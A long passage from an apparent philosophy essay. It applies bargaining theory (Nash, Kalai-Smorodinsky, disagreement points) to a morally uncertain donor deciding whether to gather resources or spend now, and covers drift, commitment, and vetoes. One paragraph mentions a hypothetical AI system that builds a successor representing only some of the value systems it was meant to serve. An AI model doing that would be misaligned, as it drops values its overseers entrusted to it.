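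*Rational Bargaining* (2026) makes a related complaint. A decision maker with ordinary preferences over lotteries would randomize between two options only if she were indifferent between them, but the Nash solution can select a lottery over options that it would not select outright. In our donor's case, at a credence of 0.8, the Nash product is 0 for spending, 0.700 for gathering and 0.718 for the mixture, so the Nash solution selects the mixture.

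Ruling out mixtures would not help much. Gathering would then beat spending at every credence, even 99%, because spending everything on one cause leaves the other delegate with no gain, which makes the product of the delegates' gains zero. That seems to give far too much weight to a theory the donor is almost sure is false.

### What happens if the talks fail

These results all measure gains from each delegate's worst outcome. Gains can instead be measured from the random dictator point, where each delegate's chance of getting its favourite option equals the credence in its theory. If the first delegate's theory has a credence of 0.8, the two delegates can expect scores of 0.8 and 0.2 without a deal. The first delegate then refuses to gather everything, because that would give it a score of only 0.7.

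They can still agree on a mixture. If the donor gathers a fraction t and spends the rest on the first cause, the gains are 0.2 − 0.3t and 0.7t − 0.2. Both are positive when t is between about 0.29 and 0.67, and the product of the gains is highest when t is about 0.36. The donor then spends 64 on the first cause now and invests 36, which grows to about 51. The two causes end up with about 89 and 25, so this time both do better than their 80 and 20.

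Doing nothing is harder to interpret. If it means that the money helps nobody, the scores are (0, 0), the same as the worst outcomes. But a person's existing arrangements often continue when she does nothing. Suppose the donor has a standing order that sends 40 to the first cause unless she cancels it, and the remaining 60 would go to waste. The disagreement point is then (0.4, 0), and the first delegate can demand better terms. Or suppose her money is already invested and will go to the two causes in equal parts next year unless she intervenes. Gathering then happens by default if the delegates fail to agree, and every other deal would be worse for one of them.

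| If the talks fail | Credence in the first theory at which the donor gathers everything | Fraction she gathers at a credence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each delegate gets its worst outcome | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.67 |
| A random dictator decides | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.36 |
| The first cause gets 40 by standing order | 0.16 to 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The money stays invested for both causes | any | 1 |

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which models compromise with the Nash product, does not treat the choice of disagreement point as a significant assumption, on the grounds that scoring a "null action" is not very different from scoring any other action. That may be true of the scoring, but we first have to decide which action is the null one, and here that decision can take the donor from gathering about a third of her money to gathering all of it. Using whatever would happen anyway as the disagreement point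 also favours gathering for anyone who keeps her savings in an investment account, and where she keeps her savings is hardly a moral reason to gather.

Using the worst outcomes has its own difficulty, because an option that nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose Abdullah splits his credence evenly between the all-species and humans-only theories, so we can leave out the exponents. Without the rat study, the worst scores among his other three grant proposals are 10 for the all-species theory and 0 for the humans-only theory. Measured from there, eradicating the disease has gains of 5 and 9, with a product of 45, while cash transfers and leaflets both have a product of 0. The rat study scores −50 on the all-species theory. With it included, cash transfers have gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, and eradicating the disease has gains of 65 and 9, with a product of 585. Abdullah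 therefore switches from eradicating the disease to cash transfers.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore see a reason to take the worst outcomes only from the Pareto frontier, the set of options that allow no Pareto improvement. Otherwise, a donor whose possible investments include a disastrous one would have the same problem as Abdullah.

### Bargaining over the division as well

Much of the problem comes from the rule that splits the 140 equally, which delegates with unequal credences have good reason to renegotiate. Suppose they can also bargain over the division, and their deal is binding. For any division of the 100 today, two patient delegates both do better if the donor gathers and divides the 140 in the same proportions. They will therefore prefer gathering to spending at every credence, though they can still disagree about how large each share should be.

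At a credence of 0.8, the asymmetric Nash solution divides the 140 in proportion to credence, giving 112 and 28. The symmetric version, which leaves out the exponents, could be more suitable if credences have already determined what each delegate owns, as they do in the Moral Marketplace. The delegates then start from the 80 and 20 they would get by spending their shares now, and gathering adds 40. Nash showed that his solution gives people equal gains when they value money in proportion to its amount. Each delegate therefore gains 20, and the division is 100 and 40.

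| If the talks fail | Asymmetric solution | Symmetric solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each delegate gets nothing | 112 and 28 | 70 and 70 |
| Each spends its share now (80 and 20) | 112 and 28 | 100 and 40 |

An equal division of the surplus makes some sense if neither delegate can gather alone. The first delegate may need the second's 20 to reach the minimum investment. In the model in Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down. Two equally placed players also split the surplus evenly in this model, while differences in bargaining strength lead to uneven splits.

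For moral theories, however, the symmetric version brings back the counting problem. If we describe the second theory as two identical theories with 10% credence each, there are three delegates, and each gets a third of the surplus, about 13. The first ends up with 93 instead of 100, and the two copies together get 47 instead of 40, although only our description of the donor's doubts has changed. The symmetric version also greatly favors unlikely theories, since a delegate with 1% credence would go from 1 to 21. Both seem to be good reasons to prefer 112 and 28.

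The random dictator point changes once the division is open to bargaining. Either theory, if it controlled the decision, would recommend gathering and then spending all 140 on its own cause, so the donor gathers resources whichever theory wins. The lottery is therefore already worth 112 to the first theory and 28 to the second, and the delegates can gain nothing from a deal.

All this assumes that both delegates are patient, but the poverty delegate was not. Both preferred the earlier deal, with 72 for survival and 68 for poverty, to spending their shares of 60 and 40 separately. But the poverty delegate values a pound next year at 60p, so 68 next year is worth only about 41 to it today, and both delegates would prefer a lottery. In this lottery, there is a 52% chance that the donor invests everything and later spends all 140 on survival, and a 48% chance that she spends all 100 on poverty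 today. The survival delegate can expect about 73, and the poverty delegate 48.

The lottery does better because it never makes the impatient delegate wait. The Nash solution allows lotteries, so the delegates would choose one like this, with odds of about 53 to 47 if the asymmetric version measures their gains from 60 and 40. The donor may well feel that she should not leave the whole budget to chance, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's doubts about weighted coins support her. But someone who uses the Nash solution to argue for gathering cannot easily ignore it when it selects a lottery with a 47% chance of spending the money today.

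### What else could be the second choice?

In the donor's original problem, gathering wins because it scores 0.7 on both theories. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) treats the courses of action as "abstract objects without special qualities" and uses only how much each person likes the results. Any other option that scores 0.7 on both theories would therefore do just as well.

Research could score as well as gathering. Suppose the donor could pay for a study of cheaper ways to help people, and each delegate would value the findings as much as 70 spent on its cause. The calculations would then be the same as for gathering. If the findings were worth 75 to each, both delegates would prefer research. Keeping options open could also have the same scores, even if the budget didn't grow. For example, the donor might know in a year which projects work, and each pound might then do 1.4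 times as much good as it would today.

Another possible compromise is a cause that both theories rank second. In the Procreation case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, funding bed nets scores 3 on each theory, while each theory's favourite scores 10 and its least favourite −10. Rescaling doesn't affect the Nash solution, so we can put these scores on a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 10 and dividing by 20. The theories' favourites become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the nets become (0.65, 0.65). If we measure gains from each theory's worst outcome, nets win outright for credences between 0.35 and 0.65, for the same reason that gathering won between 0.3 and 0.7.

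The best shared option may be a trade across two decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving $1 million to local homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but gives far more weight to where the money goes. The common-sense theory slightly favours giving to the homeless but opposes killing much more strongly. Jenny can let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which follows each theory on the decision it weights more heavily. This option scores 9 on both theories, on a scale from −10 for the worst outcome to 10 for the best.

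On a scale from 0 to 1, Jenny's compromise scores 0.95 for each delegate. If she could also gather resources, and that scored 0.7 for each, both delegates would still prefer the compromise. However, the compromise is possible only if the delegates settle both decisions together. If they take them one at a time, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each under the Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this dependence on how decisions are grouped as a serious fault in the bargaining approach, because there is no natural answer to how many to combine. It also means that gathering will look better when the parliament has few decisions to make, because the delegates then have less to trade.

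There is still a case for gathering resources, but it depends on facts about the theories and the world. Bed nets suit Jane's two theories, but they might have no value under a third. Money is useful to a wider range of theories, so it is more likely to remain an acceptable second choice as the number of delegates grows. However, the terms for dividing the money matter more when there are many delegates. If five theories share the 140 equally, each gets 28, and gathering wins outright only when no theory has more than 28% credence. A delegate whose theory has 40% credence would insist on some spending now or a larger share later.

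Greaves points out that the Nash formula has trouble with a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. Its delegate never gains anything, so every product is zero and the formula can't rank the deals. The satisfied delegate who wants 20 and already owns 40 causes the same problem for gathering. Leaving such delegates out of the calculation seems sensible, but it is an addition to the Nash solution.

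### A check on Nash's axioms

Nash's fourth requirement, about removing options, is the most controversial. Suppose the donor's credences are equal, doing nothing scores (0, 0), and the charity for the second cause closes for a year. The donor can no longer spend everything on that cause now, but she can still gather. The delegates chose gathering when they had more options, so under Nash's requirement they must still choose it. One might reply that the second delegate should lower its expectations because its best outcome is now worse.

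Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. They replaced the requirement about removing options with monotonicity, which says that if the most the second person could get goes up for every amount the first person might get, the second person must not end up with less. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each person gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

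When both of the donor's charities are open, each delegate can gain at most 1. The deal that gives them equal fractions of that maximum is gathering, at 0.7 each, so the two solutions agree when credences are equal. When the second charity closes, its delegate can gain at most 0.7. To give both delegates equal fractions of their maximum gains, the donor now gathers only 77% of her budget and spends the rest on the first cause.

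The original Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't include credences. One natural way to add them is to make the fractions proportional to credence. At a credence of 0.8, the first delegate's fraction must be four times the second's, and the donor gathers only 32% of her budget, compared with 67% under the Nash solution measured from the same worst outcomes. She gathers everything only if her credences are exactly equal, so the range from 0.3 to 0.7 depends heavily on Nash's axioms. The choice of solution matters less when two patient delegates can also bargain over the division. Both solutions then recommend gathering everything, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions are the same as before: 112 and 28 with credences added in this way, or 100 and 40 without them if each delegate could otherwise spend its own share.

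*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) compares the two solutions as compromises between agents with different values and concludes that Nash's may be a good Schelling point, an outcome that people can expect one another to choose without discussion. This advantage matters less to delegates, who can discuss the outcome for as long as they like.

Monotonicity also bears on whether a delegate should want more resources. Suppose again that the donor's credences are equal and that she would gather under the Nash solution, with a score of 0.7 for each delegate. Now suppose that growth would also bring her influence she could use to start a project that scores 1 on the first theory and 0.6 on the second. The product of these scores is 0.6, which no other option or lottery exceeds, so the Nash solution selects the project. The second delegate's score falls from 0.7 to 0.6, although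 the donor's options have only improved. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the donor would hold a lottery between the project and the second theory's favourite option, and both delegates' scores would rise to about 0.71. So if the second delegate expects the Nash solution to settle how the donor uses her new influence, they have a reason to oppose her getting it.

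## Who controls the resources later, and can delegates rely on the deal?

A delegate who agrees to gather resources gives up something now for a share of something larger later, so the deal is worth only as much as the share the delegate expects to receive. Suppose again that the donor has 100, which will grow to 140 in a year, and that she divides her credence equally between two theories. Each theory's delegate could have 50 today. If neither minds waiting, each will refuse the deal unless it expects at least 50 of the later 140, a share of about 0.36.

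Both delegates would accept equal shares next year, which would give them 70 each. But before then, the donor's credences may change, or a delegate who has become stronger may want to renegotiate. The donor may also ignore the delegates' agreement when she divides the money.

### Do delegates keep what they save?

Delegates who own their shares can each invest without consulting the others, but only if they still own the proceeds a year later. Even the Moral Marketplace doesn't guarantee that. Kaczmarek and colleagues model one choice situation at a time, and in each the delegates' shares depend on the agent's credences. If the donor builds a new model next year, she will divide whatever money she has then according to her credences at that time, regardless of which delegate saved it.

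This gives each delegate a reason to spend. If one delegate invests its 50 and the other spends, the investment grows to 70, and next year the donor splits it equally. The delegate who saved gets 35, while the other gets 50 today and 35 next year.

| | The other delegate saves | The other delegate spends |
|---|---|---|
| This delegate saves | 70 | 35 |
| This delegate spends | 85 | 50 |

Spending gets a delegate 15 more than saving, whatever the other delegate does, yet both would do better if both saved. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract to save would solve it, so delegates do need an agreement when savings are shared. Plant supposes that delegates are entitled to their share of the agent's future resources as well as her present ones. That helps only if it means a delegate who saves 50 today owns the resulting 70.

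### When each delegate expects the evidence to favour it

Changes in the donor's credences sound like a threat to any agreement. In one important case they make agreement easier.

Suppose the donor will spend the year studying the arguments for both theories, and that her study has an 80% chance of favouring the true theory, whichever that is. Since she starts with equal credences, her credence in the theory that her study favours will rise to 0.8, and she will divide the budget 80 to 20.

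Each delegate is certain of its own theory, so it expects the test to favour that theory 80% of the time. Its expected share is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or about 95 of the 140. The other delegate expects the same. They can't both be right, because their expected shares add up to 1.36. If the first theory is true, the second delegate will get only 0.32 on average, or about 45, which is less than the 50 it could have had today. But the second delegate is certain that the first theory is false, so both agree to wait.

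The donor has reason to want this deal even though the delegates agree to it out of overconfidence. She doesn't know which theory is true, but she does know that the true one will receive 68% of the later budget on average, compared with 50% if she divides the money today. The delegates would accept the deal even if the budget did not grow, or even if it shrank from 100 to 74, because 68% of 74 is still slightly more than 50.

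The example depends on the assumption that each delegate predicts the test result as the donor would if she took that delegate's theory to be true. If the delegates instead shared the donor's own belief that either result is equally likely, each would expect a share of 0.5, and the test would not affect whether they agree.

### Pareto-optimal bets

The computer scientist Andrew Critch proved a general result about agreements of this kind in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). He considers two parties with different aims and beliefs who are deciding whether to build a machine that will act for both of them. They might be two countries or a couple buying a household robot. He asks what the machine must do for its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

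In his main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake equally, each gets a value of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

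A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights cannot do as well for both. It would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least two-thirds, and it would do so whatever the colour. With equal weights it always splits the cake. Critch's theorem states how the weights have to change. After the machine has made some observations, the weight on each party's interests must be proportional to

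starting weight × probability that the party gave to those observations

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so their weights are now in the ratio 9 to 1, and Alice gets the cake. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the process to settling a bet. Two people may bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, even if neither would base any other decision on the answer. His year of birth then matters a great deal to whoever holds the stakes, because it determines who gets the money.

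The formula gives the donor's delegates new weights that match her new credences. Each delegate starts with a weight of 0.5. The first gave a probability of 0.8 to the test favouring the first theory, and the second gave it 0.2. If the test does favour that theory, the delegates' weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and so do the donor's credences in the two theories.

However, the theorem doesn't always support dividing the money in proportion to those weights. If twice the money does a delegate's cause twice as much good, a Pareto-optimal policy gives the whole budget to the delegate whose theory the test favours. Delegates will want to take this gamble, because each expects 80% of the 140, or 112, compared with 95 from a proportional division. Dividing by the new credences is exactly right if instead each doubling of a delegate's money does the same amount of good. Delegates whose returns diminish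 this steeply will be content with the donor's usual practice.

Critch also points out that the theorem doesn't account for each party's fallback if there is no deal. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too, since any change that helps Bob makes her worse off. So the delegates can use the theorem to work out how their weights should change with the evidence, but they still need to choose starting weights and check that each delegate expects more than the 50 it could have today.

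The theorem concerns beliefs about what a machine will observe, so applying it to moral theories takes some interpretation. Critch discusses a reading in which the weights are probabilities about a hidden variable that determines both how the world works and which aims are correct. He finds this somewhat unnatural, because he introduced the variable only for his proof and because combining "is" with "ought" like this is often considered a mistake. But he adds that people who shift their priorities in this way might feel they were discovering an answer to a moral question.

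A morally uncertain donor already believes in something like the hidden variable, namely whichever theory is true. Her delegates have something to bet on only if she also believes that the arguments she will find convincing depend on which theory that is.

In another respect, the theorem fits delegates better than people. It assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two sensible people who learned that they disagreed so sharply would probably both become less confident, but delegates are certain of their theories by definition.

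In the published version, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell also built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets. They explain that the policy appeals to both parties because each judges it by its own beliefs *before* the agent has acted. But once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob would much rather have half of it.

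### When credences drift

People's moral views also change for reasons unrelated to the truth. Suppose the donor takes a job in finance to gather money faster. One of her two theories requires large sacrifices, and she expects a few years among well-paid colleagues to lower her credence in it from 0.5 to 0.3 without giving her any reason to think it false.

Both delegates foresee this, so the delegate for the demanding theory, who expects 30% of 140, or 42, refuses to wait. The other expects 98 and is eager to wait. They could agree to wait only if the budget grew by at least 67%.

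Unpredictable drift has a different effect. Suppose the donor's credence in each theory is equally likely to become 0.8 or 0.2, depending on whom she befriends. Her forecast of her own credences is the same as it was before the test. But the delegates no longer expect to be proved right, because which theory is true doesn't affect whom she befriends, so each expects a share of 0.5.

| What changes the donor's credences | Delegates' expected later shares | Budget next year that both need |
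|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 and 0.50 | 100 |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | 0.68 and 0.68 | 74 |
| Random drift to 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 100 |
| Predictable drift away from one theory | 0.30 and 0.70 | 167 |

(These figures assume constant returns. If the good a delegate does rises with the square root of its money, random drift has a cost as well, and the budget must reach about 111 before both delegates will accept the risk.)

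Fixing the shares now, so that each delegate gets 70 next year whatever the donor then believes, would protect them from drift but also stop them from responding to evidence. If the donor studies and becomes 80% confident in one theory, she would still have to give half her money to the other. The delegates would prefer shares that respond to evidence and ignore drift, but someone would have to tell the two apart, and a donor whose views have drifted will probably believe she has learned something.

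The delegates could compromise on a minimum share. Suppose the donor divides the money by her credences next year but guarantees each delegate at least 36%. Each is then sure of at least 50, so neither can lose by waiting. If she takes the test, the delegate whose theory it favours gets 64% and the other gets 36%, so each expects about 58%, or 82. They give up some of their expected gain from the test in return for protection against everything else that might change her mind.

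### Would delegates want the agent to learn?

Plant doubts that a bargaining approach can explain why moral information is valuable. In his case Wise Philanthropist, someone has 40% credence in a theory that prioritises AI safety and 60% in one that prioritises reducing poverty. She could allocate her resources now or first study more moral philosophy, after which she suspects she would have 50% credence in each. The AI safety delegate would be wholly in favour of her studying, because it would gain ten percentage points, while the poverty delegate would lose ten and be wholly against it.

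Plant wonders whether the delegate who stands to lose might overpower the other and stop the agent from studying, or whether the delegate who stands to gain might study in its own share of her time. He puts a question mark for internal bargaining on this feature in his table comparing approaches to moral uncertainty.

The case is odd, though, because the philanthropist can predict which way her studies will move her. If she expects good arguments to bring her to 50%, she already has a reason to be at 50%. If she handles evidence consistently, her current credence equals the average of the credences she might end up with. The predictable shift in Plant's case therefore looks more like drift than learning.

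Suppose instead that she starts from 40% and 60% and takes a test that is right 80% of the time. If it favours the AI safety theory, her credence in that theory rises to about 73%. Otherwise it falls to about 14%. She thinks there is a 44% chance of the first result, so her average later credence is still 40%. Her delegates see it differently:

- The AI safety delegate expects a share of 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 61%.
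- The poverty delegate expects 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 74%.

Both now want her to study. At least for delegates who predict evidence in this way, Plant's problem goes away, and a plan to gather resources and study in the meantime may be easier to agree on than a plan to gather alone. But they want her to study only because each is sure that it will win, which is not quite the open-minded interest in the truth that people usually have in mind when they praise moral inquiry. (MEC gives the agent a reason to study without any such detour.)

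Plant suggests adding undecided delegates. They would naturally support gathering, since they don't yet know what to spend money on. With a fifth of the seats, they would invest their 20 while the other delegates argued. But undecided delegates are themselves morally uncertain, so Plant can't easily include them and keep his reply to the threat of an infinite regress. He replies that it makes no sense to ask what delegates should do if they are uncertain, because he has stipulated that they are certain.

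### Parties that may lose power

Elected governments face a similar problem. A party in office can save public money, but its opponents may end up spending it. Suppose the party controls 100 this year, which would grow to 140 by next year if saved, and values only its own programmes. If it has a probability p of winning the next election, saving is worth 140p to it, so it saves only if p is more than about 71%. Below that, it would rather spend the 100 and borrow more, even at 40% interest, because its opponents may have to repay the debt.

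In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini model parties that disagree about which public goods to buy and take turns in office. Governments in the model borrow more than a planner who stayed in charge would, and debt is higher when the parties disagree more or the current government is less likely to be re-elected.

Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson described a more deliberate use of debt in *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (1989). A government that wants low public spending and expects a higher-spending successor may borrow more than it would if it were staying in office, so that the successor has less to spend. Similarly, the anti-natalist delegate in the Procreation case could prefer that Jane have no savings at all if it expected the total utilitarian to control them later.

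These models show that parties can fail to save even when saving would benefit them all, though they don't by themselves establish how much of any real country's debt comes from electoral rivalry. In the example, suppose p is 50%. The party in office could save everything on condition that it gets 105 of the 140 next year and its opponents get 35, whoever wins. Both would do better than if the party in office spent the 100 now. But if the opponents win the election, they will control the whole 140, and a new parliament can usually repeal what an old one has passed.

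The political scientist James Fearon found a similar obstacle to peace. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state that will soon be much stronger cannot credibly promise to restrain itself later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

The donor's delegates can get into the same position without any violence. Suppose two delegates each own 50 now, and their money will grow only if they pool all 100, which would become 140 next year. Predictable drift will reduce the first delegate's share to 0.2 by then, so it would get only 28 and refuses to invest. The second delegate would get 112 and would gladly give the first 30. They would then have 82 and 58, and both would be better off than they are today. But the second delegate can't make that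 payment now, because all the money is in the investment, and it will have no reason to make it next year.

### Binding the delegates and binding the donor

Fear of retaliation sometimes replaces a binding promise. Plant considers a case where the stronger delegate could impose its choice of dinner on the weaker one. He replies that the weaker delegate would then refuse to help when the stronger one later needed it, so the stronger delegate would usually do better to cooperate. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

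This reply works well for dinners but less well for a plan to gather resources for years and then divide them once, because the parliament may never face another decision as important as that division. A delegate whose credence has fallen to 0.2 will also have little left to withhold.

A simpler solution, which no real legislature has, is to stipulate that the delegates keep their promises. Whoever designs the parliament can do this because the delegates are imaginary. Kaczmarek and colleagues do something similar when the agent can't divide a decision between theories. Each delegate gets a lottery ticket for control of the decision, but before the draw the delegates may sign binding contracts about what the winner will do. With such contracts, the second delegate can promise 30 of next year's money and the first can rely on it.

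But the donor is real, and a stipulation about her imaginary delegates doesn't bind her. Suppose the delegates agree to divide next year's money equally, but by then she has become 80% confident in the first theory. Under rules for moral uncertainty, what is appropriate for her depends on her credences, which now favour that theory. If she ignores the old agreement, she breaks no promise to anyone real. To give her a reason to keep it, we would have to add that she should honour her delegates' past bargains even when a new session would reach a different one.

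She can also bind herself by ordinary means, such as putting the money into a trust whose rules fix how the trustees must divide it, or signing over the first delegate's share today to a charity that will invest it. Money is easier to commit in this way than resources such as a reputation or a network of political allies. If the donor spends ten years building either of those, no trustee can hold half of it for a theory that she may later abandon. A delegate who fears drift therefore takes a greater risk by agreeing to gather influence than by agreeing to gather the same value in money.

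### Deciding together or one at a time

Even delegates who always keep their promises can bargain only over what is on the agenda. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and where to give $1 million. Her two decisions show how much the agenda can matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt score the four combinations as follows, with the total utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

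| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

For the total utilitarian delegate, the donation makes a difference of 19 points and the killing a difference of only 1. For the common-sense delegate it is the other way round, so each can score 9 if they settle both questions together. If they settle them separately, the Nash solution selects a coin toss for each question. All four combinations are then equally likely, and each delegate's expected score is 0. There is a one-in-four chance that Jenny will both kill someone and give the money to the homeless, which both theories rank close to the bottom.

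Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle, an agent could avoid it by choosing once among complete plans for the rest of her life, but nobody can do that in practice. They therefore think a usable rule should give much the same advice under many ways of grouping decisions, and the Nash solution fails this test.

Plant is less troubled by the difficulty. In his case Road Ahead, a student has 40% credence in a theory that prioritizes reducing existential risk and 60% in one that prioritizes reducing poverty. Her time and money do five times as much good in AI safety as in poverty work on the first theory, and half as much on the second. If her delegates treated her career and her donations as separate questions, they might split her working life 40 to 60 between the two fields and leave her ineffective in both. If they treated the questions together, she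 could specialize in one field and give much more of her money to the other. Plant concludes that planning a life is complicated, even for people with no moral doubts, and that this is no reason to prefer a simpler rule.

Gathering and spending are also easy to separate because they happen at different times. In the earlier example, the survival delegate has 60 of today's 100 and the impatient poverty delegate has 40. If one session covers both years, they can pool the money and make the same deal as before, with 72 for survival and 68 for poverty.

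Now suppose that today's session decides only whether to invest, and another session next year decides how to spend. By then the wait will be over, so the poverty delegate will no longer get extra money for its impatience. The donor will divide the 140 by her credences, 84 to 56. The poverty delegate foresees this and prefers 40 today to 56 next year, so it votes against investing, and both delegates lose a deal that would have benefited them. This can happen even if credences stay the same and nobody breaks a promise.

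Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled way to decide how much to include in one session. They propose that an agent's options are the plans she is able to decide on now, a view they call decisionism and base on work by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Jenny can easily consider all four combinations and decide on one, so she should treat the two questions as a single choice and take the compromise. She can't decide today on a plan for every contingency in the rest of her life, so such a plan isn't one of her options. They also note that the same problem arises for a version of MEC that rescales each theory's scores when theories have no common unit.

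Decisionism seems right about Jenny. When it is applied to gathering resources, much depends on what counts as being able to decide, which Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open. The donor can instruct a trust today to invest her 100 and pay out 72 and 68 next year, so the combined plan is an option and the delegates can agree on it. If she can only resolve to divide the money that way, it is less clear whether the plan is an option. She can form the intention, but if she expects to abandon it once her credences have drifted, the poverty delegate has little reason to treat it as a settled plan.

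Open-ended gathering is harder still. Someone who goes into politics to gain influence may not know what she will be able to do with it in twenty years, so she can decide now to seek office but not how to use its powers. On the decisionist view, her delegates have to vote on the gathering alone, and each must guess how later sessions will treat it. Decisionism therefore lets delegates settle gathering and spending together when the plan is short and specific, but it helps much less when the resources are meant for uses that aren't yet known.

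### Removing a delegate

The delegates may also use the resources they gather to change who sits in the parliament. Participants in two workshops on the parliamentary model called this the problem of ensemble stability, and reported in the online effort to formalize the model that they had been unable to solve it. In their example, an AI system that acts on several value systems through something like voting is about to build a more powerful successor. It could build one that represents only some of those value systems, and each of those has reason to vote for this.

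A person can do something similar to herself, for instance by choosing friends, books and a profession that will make her forget one of her theories. Suppose the donor has credences of 40%, 35% and 25% in three theories. If nothing changes, their delegates will get 56, 49 and 35 of next year's 140. If the first two delegates remove the third and divide its share in proportion to their own, they will get about 75 and 65. Together they have three-quarters of the votes, and they gain more from removing the third if the donor gathers more.

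In the bargaining version, the third delegate can refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. Under majority voting it cannot, though it may still have an ally. Once the third delegate is gone, the first will hold 53% of the votes and can remove the second in the same way, leaving itself with all 140. If the second delegate sees this coming, it should vote to keep the third. The same is true for the smaller partner in any pair that might form a majority here, because it would be left alone with the larger one.

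## What happens when a delegate can veto or impose constraints?

A delegate who loses every vote may still be able to veto a deal. The Nash bargaining solution gives every delegate a veto because it discards any deal that leaves one of them with a loss. The delegate for a theory with a one-in-a-million chance of being true therefore has the same veto as the delegate for a theory with a 60% chance.

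A delegate with low credence can block any deal that would give it a loss, but it has little influence over the size of its gain. Credence sets the exponents in the Nash product, which is used only to choose among deals in which no delegate loses. Suppose a delegate's theory has a credence of 0.01. If a deal gives it a gain of 0.0001 instead of 1, the Nash product falls by only about 9%, because 0.0001^0.01 is about 0.91. The other delegates can therefore leave it with almost no gain. But if the deal would give it a loss of 0.0001, the deal is ruled out.

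### A theory with 1% credence

Suppose the donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours one cause and 39% in a theory that favours another. She gives the last 1% to a view we can call Hands Off, on which private money should not steer public life. Hands Off condemns putting her whole budget behind a single cause. It mildly dislikes a larger fund that she later divides between two causes, and it would most like her to leave the money alone. The scores are invented:

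| Option | First theory (60%) | Second theory (39%) | Hands Off (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend on the first cause | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Spend on the second cause | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gather resources | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

If the donor does nothing when the talks fail, the Hands Off delegate starts from a score of 1. Gathering would lower that to −0.1, and any mixture that includes another option would also leave it below 1, so the delegate refuses them all. The donor leaves her money idle, although she is 99% confident in the other two theories, which both rank gathering well above doing nothing. If her credence in Hands Off fell from 1% to zero, the other two delegates would agree to gather everything. Her credence in the first theory would then be 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61, well inside the range from 0.3 to 0.7 where gathering wins outright.

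Now suppose that a random dictator decides if the talks fail. The first two delegates can expect 0.6 and 0.39. The Hands Off delegate can expect −0.98, from a 99% chance of −1 and a 1% chance of 1. Compared with these expected values, gathering brings gains of 0.10, 0.31 and 0.88, so the delegate who blocked it before now gains the most from it. Gathering is the only unmixed option that all three accept, because spending on either cause leaves the other cause's delegate with 0, and doing nothing leaves both of those delegates with 0.

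If the delegates may mix options, the Nash solution devotes about 86% of the budget to gathering resources and the other 14% to the first cause. Removing the Hands Off delegate would not change this split, to the nearest percentage point.

In intermediate cases, when the talks fail, the donor does nothing with probability q and otherwise puts everything into one of the two causes. The Hands Off delegate's expected payoff from failed talks is then q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. It accepts gathering if this is no more than −0.1, so q can be at most 45%. The delegate's credence and the strength of its objection are the same in all these cases, and only our assumption about what happens when talks fail changes.

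MEC has no disagreement point, but it needs a common scale for the theories. With the scores in the table, gathering has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.692 and doing nothing has 0.01. If we multiply all the Hands Off scores by k, gathering has 0.693 − 0.001k and doing nothing has 0.01k, so doing nothing wins only when k is more than 63. Hands Off can therefore prevail under MEC too, but someone has to claim that its stakes are more than 63 times as large as in the table, and can be asked to justify that.

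The veto is closer to a rule called Maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score from any theory is highest. In the table, Maximin picks doing nothing, whose lowest score is 0. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) point out in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that Maximin disregards credences entirely. Unanimity also disregards credences in determining which deals are acceptable, but unlike Maximin, it doesn't require comparing one theory's score with another's.

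### Objecting to the means

Hands Off objects to what the donor would do with her money, but other theories object only to some ways of getting it. Suppose the 1% goes instead to a theory called No Deceit, which has no view about charities but forbids misleading anyone. The donor can invest honestly and have 120 next year, or mislead some investors and have 140. Either way, each cause gets half.

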